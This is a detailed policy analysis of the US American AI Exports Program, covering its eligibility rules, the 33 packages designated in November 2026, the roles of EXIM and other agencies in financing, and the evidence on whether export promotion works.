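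The Tech Corps, a new branch of the Peace Corps, the American agency that sends volunteers to developing countries, was meant to address the shortage of skills. MeriTalk reported that it would send up to 5,000 volunteers and advisers over five years to help with tasks like lesson planning in schools and data analysis in health offices. They were to start work abroad in autumn 2026, following the export programme's first sales. The Commerce Department did not designate a package until mid-November, so the volunteers may have had few such sales to follow.

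The fourth measure concerned standards for AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks by using other software. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department, would help industry write common technical rules so that agents from different suppliers could work together safely. This could help exports indirectly, because if American companies lead in writing a standard that foreign buyers then require, their products will probably meet it from the start.

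With these measures the administration moved from assembling an offer to selling it. Kratsios also reminded his hosts in the speech that the Diffusion Rule had put India in "a supposed second tier". The rule had since ended, and he could present that as a reason to buy American AI.

### Building a sales force

In January 2026, the Commerce Department was preparing to open a National AI Center in San Francisco and place more AI export officials in other American cities, according to Bloomberg Government's *Commerce Department Plans National AI Center in San Francisco* (2026). The department's *The National AI Center* says the centre's experts would connect American companies with "trusted foreign buyers" through the Foreign Commercial Service, the department's trade officers abroad. An AI company with no export experience would have one office to approach, close to where many such companies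 work.

Moksh Jawa, Commerce's chief technology officer, said the centre opened in March, but the department's web page still described it as something Commerce "is establishing" after the centre's renaming in October. By the end of July, MeriTalk reported, Jawa was saying the centre would also help federal agencies find and use commercial AI. That work may be useful, but it gives a new office another set of customers to serve.

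On 1 April, the Commerce Department opened the call for proposals that the executive order had required more than eight months earlier. Kratsios called the offer a "trusted, sovereign AI stack" in the International Trade Administration's *Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals* (2026), so the programme's advertising now included the argument from New Delhi.

The call drew 78 applications. David Fogel, the assistant secretary of commerce for global markets, told a congressional hearing in July that this was "probably three times the number" his department had estimated internally, according to IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). That implies an estimate of about 26, so Commerce designated more packages in November than the number of applications it had expected. The response shows that American companies, both small and large, thought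 the government's help was worth applying for, but it is not evidence of foreign demand.

At the same hearing, IANS reported, officials raised concerns about whether Commerce and the State Department had enough staff for their growing work promoting American business. There were also doubts about how clearly the two departments had divided that work. The Foreign Commercial Service, which leads the AI programme's work overseas, has about 200 staff and operates at roughly a third of American diplomatic posts. They promote American exports of every kind, from farm machinery to aircraft.

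Fogel replied that the service's offices cover about 95% of the world's economic output. That helps with sales to Germany or Japan, but many of the poorer countries that Kratsios had talked about in New Delhi are presumably in the remaining 5%. These countries are the most likely to need help with financing and installation, and they may find a free Chinese model especially attractive.

### Moving the goods

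A package that includes hardware also has to clear ports and customs. On 12 August 2026 the State Department announced the Pax Silica AI Assistance Project, named after the department's initiative to secure AI supply chains. The initiative's members include Japan, South Korea, Britain and the UAE.

The department hopes to spend up to $50 million of foreign aid on a digital platform that records where chips, data centre equipment and critical minerals come from and certifies them. Certified goods could then move faster between partner countries. According to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026), the project will begin with a trial at Panama's ports and customs agencies, and the department would extend it to other countries if that goes well. Panama had shown interest, and about 3% of the world's maritime trade passes through its canal.

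The project makes trade easier for goods that someone has already bought and that American law already allows. It could also help enforce export controls, since a record of where chips came from and went would make it harder to divert them to China. The department still had to work with Congress to commit the money.

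## How packages qualify and which 33 were chosen

Companies filed 78 applications by the end of June 2026, and each had to meet conditions that the International Trade Administration had published in the Federal Register in April. Most of the conditions concern who owns the companies in a package and where its parts come from, and few concern how well the product works. The rules also help explain some odd features of the November list. For example, AMD, a rival of Nvidia in AI chips, leads a third of the packages.

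### The consortium and its leader

The anchor member must be an American company with its main place of business in the United States. The American subsidiary of a foreign group can join a consortium but cannot lead one. An anchor must also affirm that it has sold products or services abroad and can manage delivery in several countries. Commerce set no minimum size, so a smaller company like Armada can lead a consortium on the same terms as Microsoft.

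A consortium needs no particular legal form and can have any number of members. The main structural rule is that the largest supplier by value in each of the five layers must be a member. If one server maker supplies most of the value of a package's hardware, it has to join, and the anchor cannot simply promise to buy from it later. Smaller suppliers can stay outside. One company may cover several layers and belong to several consortia, with a different role in each.

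Companies from countries of concern may not take part as members, subcontractors or local partners. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) lists these countries as China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Maduro-era Venezuela. The ban also covers companies based elsewhere if nationals of those countries own a majority stake.

Local partners are the firms in the buyer's country that install and repair the system and train the staff. The rule on who can be one could be awkward in some markets, because a consortium cannot choose a telecoms operator with a Chinese majority owner, even if it is the best-equipped candidate.

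### Five layers, broadly read

A pre-set package must cover all five layers, but Commerce promised in the notice to interpret them "expansively". It counts cloud services as part of the hardware layer, so a company can cover that layer by renting out computing power rather than delivering machines.

A foreign ministry could buy Salesforce's package, for example, without owning any chips. Stan reports that Hyperforce, Salesforce's cloud architecture, runs on American infrastructure, that Informatica handles data governance, and that customers use the models, including Salesforce's own xGen family, through AI agents on a platform called Agentforce.

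A consortium must be able to supply all five layers, but under the notice an individual sale need not include all of them. A customer of a "full-stack" consortium may therefore end up with an ordinary software contract.

### American hardware by value

Commerce presumes that a package has enough American hardware if US content makes up at least 51% of the hardware layer's total value. US content means value from manufacturing in the United States, including American inputs, assembly and manufacturing-related services.

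This is hard for a country whose chip companies mostly design chips and have them made in Taiwan. How much of a chip's price counts as American depends partly on whether design work qualifies as a service associated with manufacturing, so an American brand is not enough. Applicants had to calculate the American share themselves. Assembling the servers in Texas would help, as would using American networking or cooling equipment.

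Pillsbury treats the 51% figure as something a proposal must demonstrate unless Commerce grants an exception for a foreign champion, and one part of the notice supports that reading. But under the part on how Commerce makes its decisions, a proposal that falls short is "not automatically disqualified", and one that reaches 51% is not guaranteed designation. Commerce may also ask an applicant to adjust the hardware. The figure is probably a strong expectation that officials can relax.

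The rules seem to leave some room for Chinese equipment. A company from a country of concern cannot be a member or subcontractor, but applicants must disclose any hardware-layer product that comes from one. Disclosure would serve no purpose if Commerce rejected every package that contained such products. A data centre with some Chinese-made power supplies might therefore pass after disclosure, though the rules offer no such route for a Chinese model. Pillsbury advises companies to check their exposure because Chinese firms have a large share of the global hardware supply chain.

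### Which models may go in

A model has to pass two ownership tests. First, neither a country of concern nor its nationals may own or control any company that owns the model's intellectual property. Second, Americans must own and control at least 51% of that company. Closed models from American developers should normally pass both tests, but a closed model from a French or Canadian developer fails the second.

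An open-weight model can also meet the second test if an American company that passes both tests deploys, integrates, fine-tunes, secures and supports it. For example, the French developer Mistral has published the weights of many of its models. If IBM installed one on a customer's servers, adapted it and maintained it, the model could go into an American package for Germany or Brazil.

Mistral might earn little from such a sale because its weights are free or cheap. Most of the value in the model layer would lie in IBM's services, so IBM would be the member that the rules require. This arrangement lets American companies profit from other countries' open models and gives the customer a wider choice than an all-American rule would.

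Commerce will not designate any consortium with an open-weight model whose developer is based in a country of concern or has a majority owner from one. This excludes models from Chinese developers, regardless of who supports them. The Berlin think tank GPPi lists DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and Moonshot's Kimi as excluded models in *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026). A package would be ineligible even if an American company hosted Kimi on American chips in an American data centre and sent no data to China.

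Commerce could have treated Chinese weights like French ones, since the technical arrangement is the same. A security argument for treating them differently is that nobody can fully inspect a model's parameters, and the model might contain biases or hidden behaviour that fine-tuning would not remove. But the order behind the programme aims to reduce dependence on adversaries' AI, and a package containing Qwen would spread that AI instead. Simpson Thacher's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026), another law firm's commentary, describes the notice as clearly designed to move American companies and their partners away from Chinese AI.

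The exclusion applies to the package, not the buyer. Because a sale may cover only some layers, a foreign university could in principle buy the hardware, data tools and security from a designated consortium and download Qwen separately. Unless the contract or an export licence forbade this, American officials would then have helped to build a data centre that runs a Chinese model, although the United States would still have sold the most expensive layer.

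### An American model built on a Chinese one

Commerce did not specify in the notice how it would treat a Chinese model that an American company fine-tunes and offers as its own. Hugging Face's count of very large American models showed that this is common.

An applicant could plausibly argue that a model fine-tuned from a Chinese one qualifies. The exclusion covers open-weight models "developed by" Chinese entities, and a company that has spent months training Qwen on medical records might reasonably call itself the developer of the result. If it then kept the new weights private, its model would no longer be open-weight, and the exclusion would not literally apply.

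The argument against is stronger. The first ownership test covers any entity that owns the intellectual property in the model, whether the model is open or closed. Qwen's Apache licence lets others alter and sell the weights, but it does not transfer whatever rights Alibaba has in them. Simpson Thacher similarly says that no model in the proposal may be the intellectual property of a Chinese company. Lawyers still disagree about whether copyright protects model weights, so this argument is less secure than it would be for ordinary software.

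The wording on models from friendly countries also suggests that fine-tuning a Qwen model does not make it American. Commerce lists fine-tuning among the services that an American company performs to make a foreign open-weight model eligible, so a fine-tuned Mistral model is still a foreign model with American support. It would be odd to treat a fine-tuned Qwen model differently.

So a fine-tuned Chinese model would probably fail, as would one that an American company had only compressed or converted to run on its own chips. But a model that an American company trained from scratch on text generated by a Chinese model would probably pass, because the American company developed it and it contains none of the Chinese weights.

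Commerce could miss a renamed Qwen model if officials relied only on the required fields. Applicants must give enough ownership information to show that they comply, and they must name additional large suppliers for the hardware, data and application layers. The notice has no similar requirement for the model layer, and it does not require applicants to say which base model a developer started from, though honest applicants would presumably disclose it.

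### Foreign champions, at home only

The National Champion Enterprise rule carries out the concession the administration announced in New Delhi. Foreign companies from outside the countries of concern can join any consortium, and they can be the main supplier of data tools, security or applications for any market without special permission. They need the exception only to be the main supplier for the hardware or model layers.

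Commerce grants it only in "exceptional cases". The consortium must request it in its proposal and explain why including the foreign company serves American interests. Commerce then consults the State and Energy departments, the White House science office and the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department).

If Mistral became the champion for France, to use GPPi's example, the home-country limit would bar Commerce from designating the same package for export to any other country, according to Pillsbury's explanation of the rule.

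This fits Europe badly because an ordinary package may target a regional bloc, such as the European Union, but a package built around Mistral's closed model could go only to France. A German ministry that wanted a European model inside an American package would have to choose one with open weights and let an American company run it. Most countries have no AI champion of their own and gain nothing from the exception.

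The limit makes sense for Washington. The exception is meant to win over governments that insist on a local company, and a French company would not satisfy that demand in Germany. Without the limit, American diplomats could also end up promoting Mistral over OpenAI in Brazil. But a foreign developer that hopes to grow abroad gets American help only in its home market, where it needs help least.

Commerce may waive the rules on model ownership for a National Champion Enterprise, and the exclusion of Chinese open-weight models appears among those rules. Read literally, the notice might let Commerce accept a consortium's package for Singapore that included the version of SEA-LION that AI Singapore built on Qwen. But the exclusion is worded without exceptions, and approving a Qwen derivative would defeat much of its purpose.

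### The competition statement

Every proposal must name at least one target market, which can be a country, a region or the whole world. It must also identify the foreign competition there and explain why the package would advance American interests. Applicants did not need a buyer, although they could attach letters of intent.

Commerce said that a proposal would generally have a stronger case if the market had demonstrated demand and American involvement could sway a buyer choosing between American technology and technology from a country of concern. A package for a country whose government is considering a Huawei data centre would therefore fit much better than one for a country whose ministries already use Microsoft's cloud and have no Chinese bidder.

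The two conditions can conflict. A letter from an eager customer is good evidence of demand, but it also suggests that the customer might have bought anyway. *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) warned about such deals in June and urged the administration to use the programme as economic statecraft, not merely to approve sales that companies would pursue without it.

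The competition statement gives officials the information they need to follow that advice but does not require them to follow it. Commerce reserved the right to designate a package for any foreign market if that serves the national interest. Salesforce says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries. Its package may well help it reach new buyers, but a company with that record can sell to some foreign ministries without American diplomats' help.

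### The decision, and what the label tells a buyer

In the last step, the secretary of commerce decides whether the proposal is in the national interest, in consultation with the same departments and the White House science office. Officials consider whether the proposal follows the programme's rules and would advance the aims of the 2025 executive order, what national security risks it carries, and how well its security measures match American standards. They can weigh these factors differently for each proposal and market.

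Commerce does not rank the proposals or use a fixed scoring formula, and it set no limit on the number of packages. According to the notice, "Any proposal determined to be in the national interest will be designated." Two rival packages for the same country can therefore both be designated.

For a buyer, designation is mainly a check on a package's origin and security, rather than a rating of its quality. It means that an American company leads the group, that the group has no Chinese members, and that the model's owner or supporter has met the American ownership rules. It also means that the applicant described its privacy and security measures and named the standards they follow, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology's Cybersecurity Framework. Some of this would be useful to a health ministry worried about who might have access to patient records.

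The same ministry would learn very little about whether the system can read a handwritten referral in Swahili. The notice requires no test of the models' accuracy, no comparison of prices and no record of how often the service fails. Even for international experience, the anchor member only has to affirm that it has it. On its website, the Department of Commerce calls the packages "vetted", but the vetting mainly covers ownership and security.

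Leaving the list unranked is defensible because the leading models change every few months, and a ranking that officials drew up in June would have been out of date by November. Trade officers are also poorly placed to judge which American company's model is better, and companies would lobby hard over every place in the ranking. An unranked list leaves the choice to buyers, who know what they need the system to do.

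The label does little to distinguish the 33 American packages from one another, so a buyer still has to run its own trials or hire someone to run them. Richer governments can do that, but a small ministry that turned to the list because it lacked expertise will probably depend on the advice of an American trade officer, whose job is to promote the whole list.

### Who leads the 33

The anchors of the 33 packages come from every layer of the stack. Nvidia and AMD design chips, Snowflake manages data, OpenAI develops models, Palo Alto Networks sells security and Salesforce sells applications. An anchor does not have to be a chip or model company, and for many customers the most important relationship is with the company that supplies the finished software.

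AMD leads 11 of the 33 packages. The other 18 anchors lead the remaining 22, so most of them lead only one. Commerce set no limit on how many consortia a company may lead.

The most likely reason AMD wanted so many packages is that it makes chips but has no well-known large model, so it needs partners for most of the other layers. Different partners or markets can justify separate proposals, and a package with a foreign champion would need to be separate because it can cover only one country. AMD also has more to gain than Nvidia from an official introduction, since most buyers already choose Nvidia's chips by default. This is an inference from the rules and AMD's market position, and the company may have had other reasons.

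AMD publishes many models that it has converted to run on its chips, including Chinese ones such as Qwen and Kimi. It can use these Chinese models to show customers how fast its chips are, but it cannot include them in the designated packages that American officials promote.

Nvidia took the opposite approach and put more than 50 companies into a single package. The rules don't require more than one leading supplier for each layer, so five members would have been enough. A group of 50 looks more like a catalogue from which to assemble a system for each customer. Smaller partners can take part without submitting their own proposals, but the buyer has more to decide.

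One applicant might submit a separate proposal for each market while another submits one for the whole world, so the number of packages is a poor measure of a company's weight in the programme. AMD's 11 packages and Nvidia's one may cover a similar range of products. Comparing sectors or countries by number of packages is unreliable for the same reason.

OpenAI's package consists of managed services, which the supplier runs and maintains for the customer. This suits a company whose flagship models are closed, and it spares the customer the work of hosting a model. However, the customer does not get a copy of the model that would keep working if the contract ended.

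Anthropic may not need to anchor its own package because it is a partner in other companies' packages. A partner's models reach the same buyers as an anchor's, and the anchor handles the paperwork and communication with the Commerce Department. Joining other firms' packages is a natural way to sell for developers whose models run on several companies' clouds.

The programme also allows open-weight models, as long as they come from the United States or a friendly country. The rules are meant to let American companies build on these models, and Salesforce's use of other developers' models shows how a package can draw on several sources. But the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so the rules exclude the ones many developers would try first.

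### The foreign partners

Some of the 33 packages involve foreign companies, including Cohere, a Canadian developer of models for businesses; the Japanese telecoms group NTT; and Humain, the Saudi company that Commerce allowed to buy Nvidia chips in 2025. None of these companies could lead a consortium, so an American company anchors each of these packages.

A foreign member needs the champion exception only if it supplies the model or the largest share of the hardware, so the presence of foreign members does not prove that Commerce has used the exception. NTT, for example, could join a package for Japan as an ordinary member by installing and maintaining the system, or by supplying less data centre capacity than an American company.

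Cohere is in a more difficult position because models are its main product. A package with a closed Cohere model would normally need the exception, and Commerce could then designate it only for Canada. But Cohere has published the weights of several models, and an American partner could support one of those and offer it in other countries under the same rule that would let IBM support a Mistral model in Germany.

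Where a package that includes Humain can be sold depends on who supplies the largest share of the hardware layer by value. If Humain owned the data centre and rented its capacity to customers, it might well be that supplier. The package would then need the exception and could serve only Saudi Arabia. If an American cloud company supplied the larger share, the same partners could seek customers across the Gulf.

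These partnerships are among the more promising parts of the list. A Japanese or Saudi buyer may trust a familiar local company more than a designation from Washington, and the local company will often know the regulators, the language and the electricity supply. A good part of the revenue from an "American" package can therefore go to foreign firms, but that may be worth accepting to win the sale.

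### Thirty-three of 78

The number of places was not fixed, so approving one package did not keep another out. The approval rate of roughly four in ten is therefore not evidence that the successful packages were better than most of the rest.

In July the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026) promised that Commerce would fully review each application. The 45 not on the first list may have failed an ownership test, left out information, or still been waiting for a decision. They were also subject to review on foreign policy grounds, according to the Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* (2026). A company that Commerce turns down may submit a revised proposal with a short explanation of the changes.

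The share of approvals is therefore likely to rise. If Commerce eventually designated 60 of the 78, the label would be even less useful for comparing packages, although all 60 would have passed the same tests. A low final number would be more informative, since it would show that Commerce was using the national-interest decision to turn packages down.

### The missed timetable

In the notice Commerce said it intended to check each proposal for completeness within 14 business days and to decide within 60 calendar days after that. A proposal filed on the last day, 30 June, should have passed the first check by 21 July and received a decision by 19 September. Commerce announced the first designations on 16 November, about eight weeks later. (Another passage of the notice allows 14 days rather than 14 business days for the first check, which would make the delay a week longer.)

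Early applicants may have waited much longer. By the same calculation, a complete proposal filed on 1 April would have been due a decision by 20 June. Commerce had said it would consider proposals on a rolling basis, but it announced the first 33 together, four and a half months after the application period closed.

The delay broke no binding deadline. Commerce had stated only an intention, and the 60 days began only once a proposal was complete, so questions to an applicant could have delayed the start. Officials also received about three times as many applications as they had expected. But in March, Axios' *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase* (2026) had already described the rollout as late and at times confused.

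The wait matters more for AI than for most exports. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, after applications had closed, and published the weights of K3's successor before Commerce named any packages. American developers also released new models in those months. The notice has no procedure for updating a package after designation, so a consortium that built its proposal around one model in June may have to ask Commerce whether it can offer customers a newer one.

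## What the government does to help a designated package win a sale

Suppose the health ministry of a middle-income country wants an AI system to summarise patient records and draft referral letters. (The ministry and the sums of money in this example are fictional.) A local software firm has offered to install a Chinese open-weight model on servers the ministry already owns. The ministry would pay the firm for its work but nothing for the model. One of the 33 American packages could do the same job with a new data centre and an American model.

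American officials can introduce the ministry to the consortium, argue for its bid, speed up its export licence and refer it to federal lenders. How much this helps depends on what is keeping the ministry from buying.

### Introductions and advocacy

The ministry may not know that the package exists, so the first kind of help is to show it Commerce's menu of designated packages. This could help a company like Armada a lot, since few health ministers will have heard of it, but Microsoft needs it much less.

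If the ministry is interested, the American embassy can arrange meetings with the consortium. If the ministry then invites bids, the ambassador or a visiting cabinet secretary can urge it to pick the American one. Officials call this advocacy, and the Commerce Department has an office for it, the Advocacy Center, which helps American companies win contracts from foreign governments and development banks. *Commercial Diplomacy, Investment, & Export Promotion* (Giamo, 2025) lists the center among more than a dozen agencies' programmes for American firms abroad. Commerce also runs background checks on foreign companies and finds local partners for exporters.

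These services existed before the AI programme, and other American companies can still use them. The Department of Commerce describes the programme on its website as an addition to its existing help for exporters, so an American company without a designation could ask the Advocacy Center to support its bid for the same contract. The designated consortium gets priority, which matters most when the embassy is short of staff, and many embassies are.

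Advocacy is best suited to a contest with another government. If Huawei were bidding to build the ministry's data centre and the Chinese ambassador were lobbying for it, the American ambassador could answer the arguments and perhaps get Washington to improve its terms. But the rival here is a local firm using a Chinese open model it downloaded, so the ambassador would be asking the minister to turn down a domestic employer in favour of a foreign one.

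The ambassador could warn the minister about trusting a Chinese model with patient records. The warning might work, though the local firm would reply that the records never leave the ministry's servers.

### A faster licence review

Some packages include advanced chips, which may need an export licence depending on the destination and the customer. In November 2026, for example, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* added a licence requirement for these chips when they go to Brazil, Indonesia and three other countries, but exempted American companies that meet reporting requirements. If the fictional ministry were in Brazil and bought the chips itself, the consortium would have to apply for a licence.

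A designated consortium can get priority review for an export licence application linked to a sale. Officials will already know a good deal about the package, because the International Trade Administration told applicants in its April notice to list the products, destinations and uses that might raise export-control questions, even if they had no buyer yet. Once a buyer signs, the consortium mainly has to identify it and explain how it will use the chips.

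With priority, the Bureau of Industry and Security decides on a licence sooner but applies the same criteria, so it will still refuse any licence it would have refused without priority. The advantage over other exporters may also be small, because a large part of the American AI industry can now ask for priority. Nvidia's package alone includes more than 50 companies.

The local firm needs no licence, since the ministry's servers are already in the country. Faster licence review therefore reduces a delay that affects only the American bid. It helps very little if the ministry is in no hurry, or if the American package runs in a cloud data centre that already has its chips.

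### Loans and guarantees from EXIM

Designation changes the terms of a sale most clearly when the buyer needs credit. The Export-Import Bank of the United States (EXIM), a federal agency that helps foreign customers pay for American exports, can lend to the buyer directly. It can also guarantee a commercial bank's loan, paying the bank if the buyer does not, or insure the American exporter against nonpayment.

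Suppose the ministry has to borrow $40 million over seven years, and a commercial bank would charge it 10% a year. It would repay the loan in equal annual instalments of about $8.2 million. If the bank lowered its rate to 6% because EXIM guaranteed the loan, the instalments would fall to about $7.2 million, and the ministry would save a little over $7 million in all, before EXIM's fees. But the local firm's offer might not require a loan at all.

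Congress has told EXIM to finance more exports in what it calls transformational sectors, which EXIM says include AI. In May, the bank launched ExportAI, an initiative that EXIM (2026) said could unlock "potentially billions in financing". It has since renamed the initiative ExportSI. The bank does not seem short of money, since it has more than $100 billion in unused lending capacity, according to The Next Web's *Trump administration moves to underwrite US AI exports*.

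The initiative's main concession is a looser requirement for American content. EXIM exists to support American jobs, so it normally wants most of an export to be American. Under an earlier chairman, Kimberly Reed, its board lowered the required share from 85% to 51% for ten sectors in which the United States competes with China, as Shalal reported for Reuters. Reed gave 5G wireless equipment as an example of a product that could not meet the 85% requirement.

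AI servers have a similar problem because much of their value comes from chips made in Asia. Under ExportSI, the bank will count some of this foreign content toward the amount it can finance if Commerce has designated the technology. On its page for the initiative, EXIM puts the gain at more than $80 million, or "roughly one-third more EXIM support". Those figures imply a sale that would otherwise have received about $240 million from the bank. The exporter can also submit a simplified statement instead of the usual detailed certification of content.

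This could let the ministry pay for most of the data centre with one EXIM-backed loan. Before, it might have needed a second, more expensive loan for the foreign parts. This benefit is also one of the few that an American company without a designation cannot easily get elsewhere in the government.

EXIM must still find a "reasonable assurance of repayment" before it approves financing. If the ministry's government is close to default, Commerce's designation will not help. The consortium can get an early indication by requesting a letter of interest during negotiations, in which EXIM states that it is willing to consider financing the sale. The ministry can then roughly compare the annual cost of the American bid with the local firm's price. But the letter is not a commitment, and EXIM decides only after a formal application.

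The ministry also can't be sure that EXIM will be able to make new loans next year. The bank's charter, the law that allows it to operate, expires on 31 December 2026 (Bureaucracy Times, *Born to Finance the Soviets, Built to Fight China*, 2026). As of 1 December, Congress had not decided whether to extend it (Fitzgerald, *US Exim Bank faces December renewal deadline*, 2026). When Congress let the charter lapse for five months in 2015, EXIM could manage its existing loans but not make new ones. Congress may well renew the charter in time.

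### Investment and feasibility studies

The US International Development Finance Corporation, or DFC, helps finance projects abroad, mainly alongside private investors. It can make or guarantee loans, sell insurance, and buy shares in companies and funds. If a private company abroad planned to build a data centre and rent capacity to a ministry in the same country, the DFC could lend to the company, buy shares in it, or insure its investors. The DFC would be a poor fit if the ministry only wanted to buy equipment.

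The DFC also has plenty of room to lend. Congress has more than tripled the ceiling on its commitments, to $205 billion, although its new commitments had fallen by 70%, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress More Than Tripled the Credit Limit of an Agency* (2026). The higher ceiling helps only if someone proposes a data centre that can earn enough to repay the loan.

The US Trade and Development Agency (USTDA) helps at an earlier stage by paying for feasibility studies and technical assistance on foreign infrastructure projects that American companies are competing for. It could pay experts to work out how many servers the ministry's hospitals need and whether the electricity supply can support them. Giamo describes a smaller State Department fund that provides foreign governments with lawyers and consultants for projects that American firms are well placed to win.

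A ministry without its own experts might value this advice more than a loan. The advice also influences what the ministry buys. If Washington pays consultants to study a project that American companies want, the consultants are unlikely to recommend running a small Chinese model on the ministry's existing servers, even if that would meet its needs.

EXIM's website gives the terms of ExportSI but doesn't name any designated package that has received money. This is not a sign of failure, because Commerce chose the packages only on 16 November, and any of the three agencies would have had to work very fast to approve a loan, an investment or a study for one of them by early December.

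### What designation does not guarantee

Under the International Trade Administration's April notice, designation does not guarantee financing, insurance, technical assistance or any other federal support. It also does not guarantee "the approval of an export license or other authorization" or "that a foreign buyer will select the designated consortium". The United States is not obliged to advocate for a consortium in any particular way, and Commerce may support a different designated consortium or an American company outside the programme.

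Even the benefits Commerce promises are conditional, and a package may receive only one of them. Commerce can refer the ministry's loan to EXIM but cannot order EXIM to approve it. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *FAQs* state that each agency keeps its own legal powers and its own standards for judging loans.

This makes it hard for the consortium to include the government's help in its bid. If it quotes the ministry a price that assumes a guaranteed loan at 6% and EXIM then declines, the ministry has to pay the full commercial rate. The local firm's offer doesn't depend on an American decision, so the ministry can sign it the same week.

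### The on-demand route and the first deals

The ministry might like the idea of American software but not want to replace servers that work. The on-demand route, which opened for applications on 30 November 2026, is meant for this kind of sale. A group of American companies could apply with an offer for this one ministry, containing only an open-weight American model, a medical application and some security software. The American model would then compete directly with the Chinese one on the same machines.

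The route also suits a small medical software company that has found a customer but has no data centre or chip partners. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had recommended letting American companies without foreign partners take part without forming a consortium. Commerce has not gone that far, but it requires fewer layers.

A government may leave a tender open for two or three months, so an on-demand applicant that waited as long as the pre-set ones did would miss the contract. The April notice covered only pre-set consortia and left on-demand ones to later guidance, so details like the 51% test for American hardware may differ for them.

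Winter-Levy and Tawil's worry about sales that companies would make anyway applies more strongly to the new route, because an on-demand applicant has already identified an opportunity and may be close to signing. But officials can check whether a Chinese supplier or model is really competing for a single contract, which is much harder to do for a package aimed at the whole world.

The large AI export agreement with Qatar that followed soon after the designations belongs with the earlier Gulf deals. On 23 November Commerce agreed to authorise up to 300,000 advanced chips for Qatar by the end of 2028, worth tens of billions of dollars. Up to 100,000 would go to QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and up to 200,000 to data centres that American companies run there. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) presents the agreement as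 the product of talks between the two governments, and mentions neither the export programme nor any designated package.

### The $383 billion claim

On 22 October 2026, the Commerce Department announced that its Advocacy Center had secured more than $383 billion in commercial deals across all its advocacy since Trump took office on 20 January 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Shatters Records with $383 Billion in Advocacy Commercial Deals* (2026) puts the total for the same part of the Biden administration at $73.4 billion, less than a fifth as much. The new total includes 216 signed contracts, with $322.6 billion of American content and, by the department's estimate, 1.3 million American jobs.

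If those contracts make up the whole total, they average almost $1.8 billion each. That is far more than a health ministry is likely to spend on AI, and it suggests that a few very big orders account for most of the total. Some of these may well be for aircraft. The International Trade Administration's *Press Releases* for September 2025 include one celebrating a deal between Boeing and Turkish Airlines, and a handful of orders like that could add tens of billions of dollars to the total.

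The more serious problem is that the figure counts deals in which officials helped, whether or not their help made a difference. An airline that has flown Boeing aircraft for decades might have ordered more without the embassy's help. Companies are more likely to ask for advocacy when a big contract is within reach, and officials have good reason to spend their time on deals that look likely to succeed. These tendencies would produce a large total even if advocacy had no effect.

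The difference from the Biden years could reflect better advocacy, but it could also reflect the timing of a few aircraft orders. In 2025 many governments were also promising to buy American goods while they negotiated over Trump's tariffs. A purchase made to avoid a tariff is arguably a success for American pressure, but it is weak evidence of what a trade officer can do for sellers of AI packages.

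The government's totals also disagree. In July a State Department official told Congress that the department had contributed to more than $515 billion in gains for American companies since January 2025, while Commerce reported $428 billion in deals during 2025 alone, according to *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race*. The October figure covers a longer period than the $428 billion but is smaller, presumably because it counts only the Advocacy Center's work. Both departments probably claim many of the same contracts, so adding the totals together would count those contracts more than once.

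### What research on export promotion has found

Economists have looked for better evidence by comparing exports that had government help with similar exports that did not. In *The Foreign Service and Foreign Trade* (2007), Andrew Rose studied exports from 22 large exporting countries to about 200 destinations. After allowing for other influences on trade, Rose found that a country's exports to a destination were about 6% to 10% higher for each additional consulate it had there. Governments tend to open consulates where their companies already do business, and this alone would create such a pattern, but Rose still found the link after trying to correct for it.

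In *The Effect of Export Promotion on Firm-Level Performance* (2018), Jakob Munch and Georg Schaur compared Danish firms that had used their government's export promotion services with similar firms that had not. The firms that used the services later had higher sales and more employees, and the benefits were clearest among small firms. This makes sense because small exporters, unlike large ones with an office in the country, often do not know whom to call in a foreign ministry.

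The two studies give good reason to think that export promotion can work, and that Commerce's programme might do more for Armada than for Microsoft. They are weaker evidence about the sale to the health ministry. Rose's result concerns the effect of having a consulate, but the United States already has an embassy in almost every country, so the programme mostly changes whom the staff help first. A consulate may also increase trade through visas and general goodwill, not just through advocacy.

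The ministry may also hesitate for different reasons than a Danish firm's customers. Introductions help when a buyer does not know about a good product, but this ministry may know the American package well and still prefer a free model, or worry about depending on a foreign government. Neither study was designed to test whether diplomats can overcome such objections or win customers away from a particular rival country.

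Commerce could learn more from its own programme by recording the contracts that all 78 applicants bid for and won. Researchers could then compare similar companies with and without a designation, much as Munch and Schaur did. The comparison would be imperfect, since Commerce presumably approved some of the stronger proposals first, but it would still be far better than a total of deals won. The Institute for Progress has urged the government to set benchmarks for the programme's success.

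### Who bears the risk

If the ministry stops repaying a loan that EXIM has guaranteed, EXIM repays the commercial bank and the US government takes the loss. The American companies have already been paid. Critics of the administration's AI policy object to such arrangements, particularly when the companies are among the richest in the world.

In *The Big AI State*, a policy brief for the research institute Data & Society, Chen (2026) argues that the administration is intervening on a very large scale to support the AI industry, not simply deregulating it. Chen says the government reduces the risk of building data centres, opens foreign markets, and buys stakes in important suppliers, and expects this to be bad for workers, communities and the environment. The brief came out four months before EXIM launched its AI initiative, but loans to foreign customers of Nvidia or Microsoft fit Chen's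 description of government support well.

The administration answers that the loans support American workers and that the country must not let competitors reach foreign markets first. When EXIM launched the initiative, its chairman, John Jovanovic, said it would strengthen American industry and help ensure that future innovation uses American technology. The bank describes its job as giving American businesses "a fighting chance" and says it has kept its rigorous standards for judging loans. Borrowers pay interest and fees, so a loan that is repaid in full need not cost taxpayers anything.

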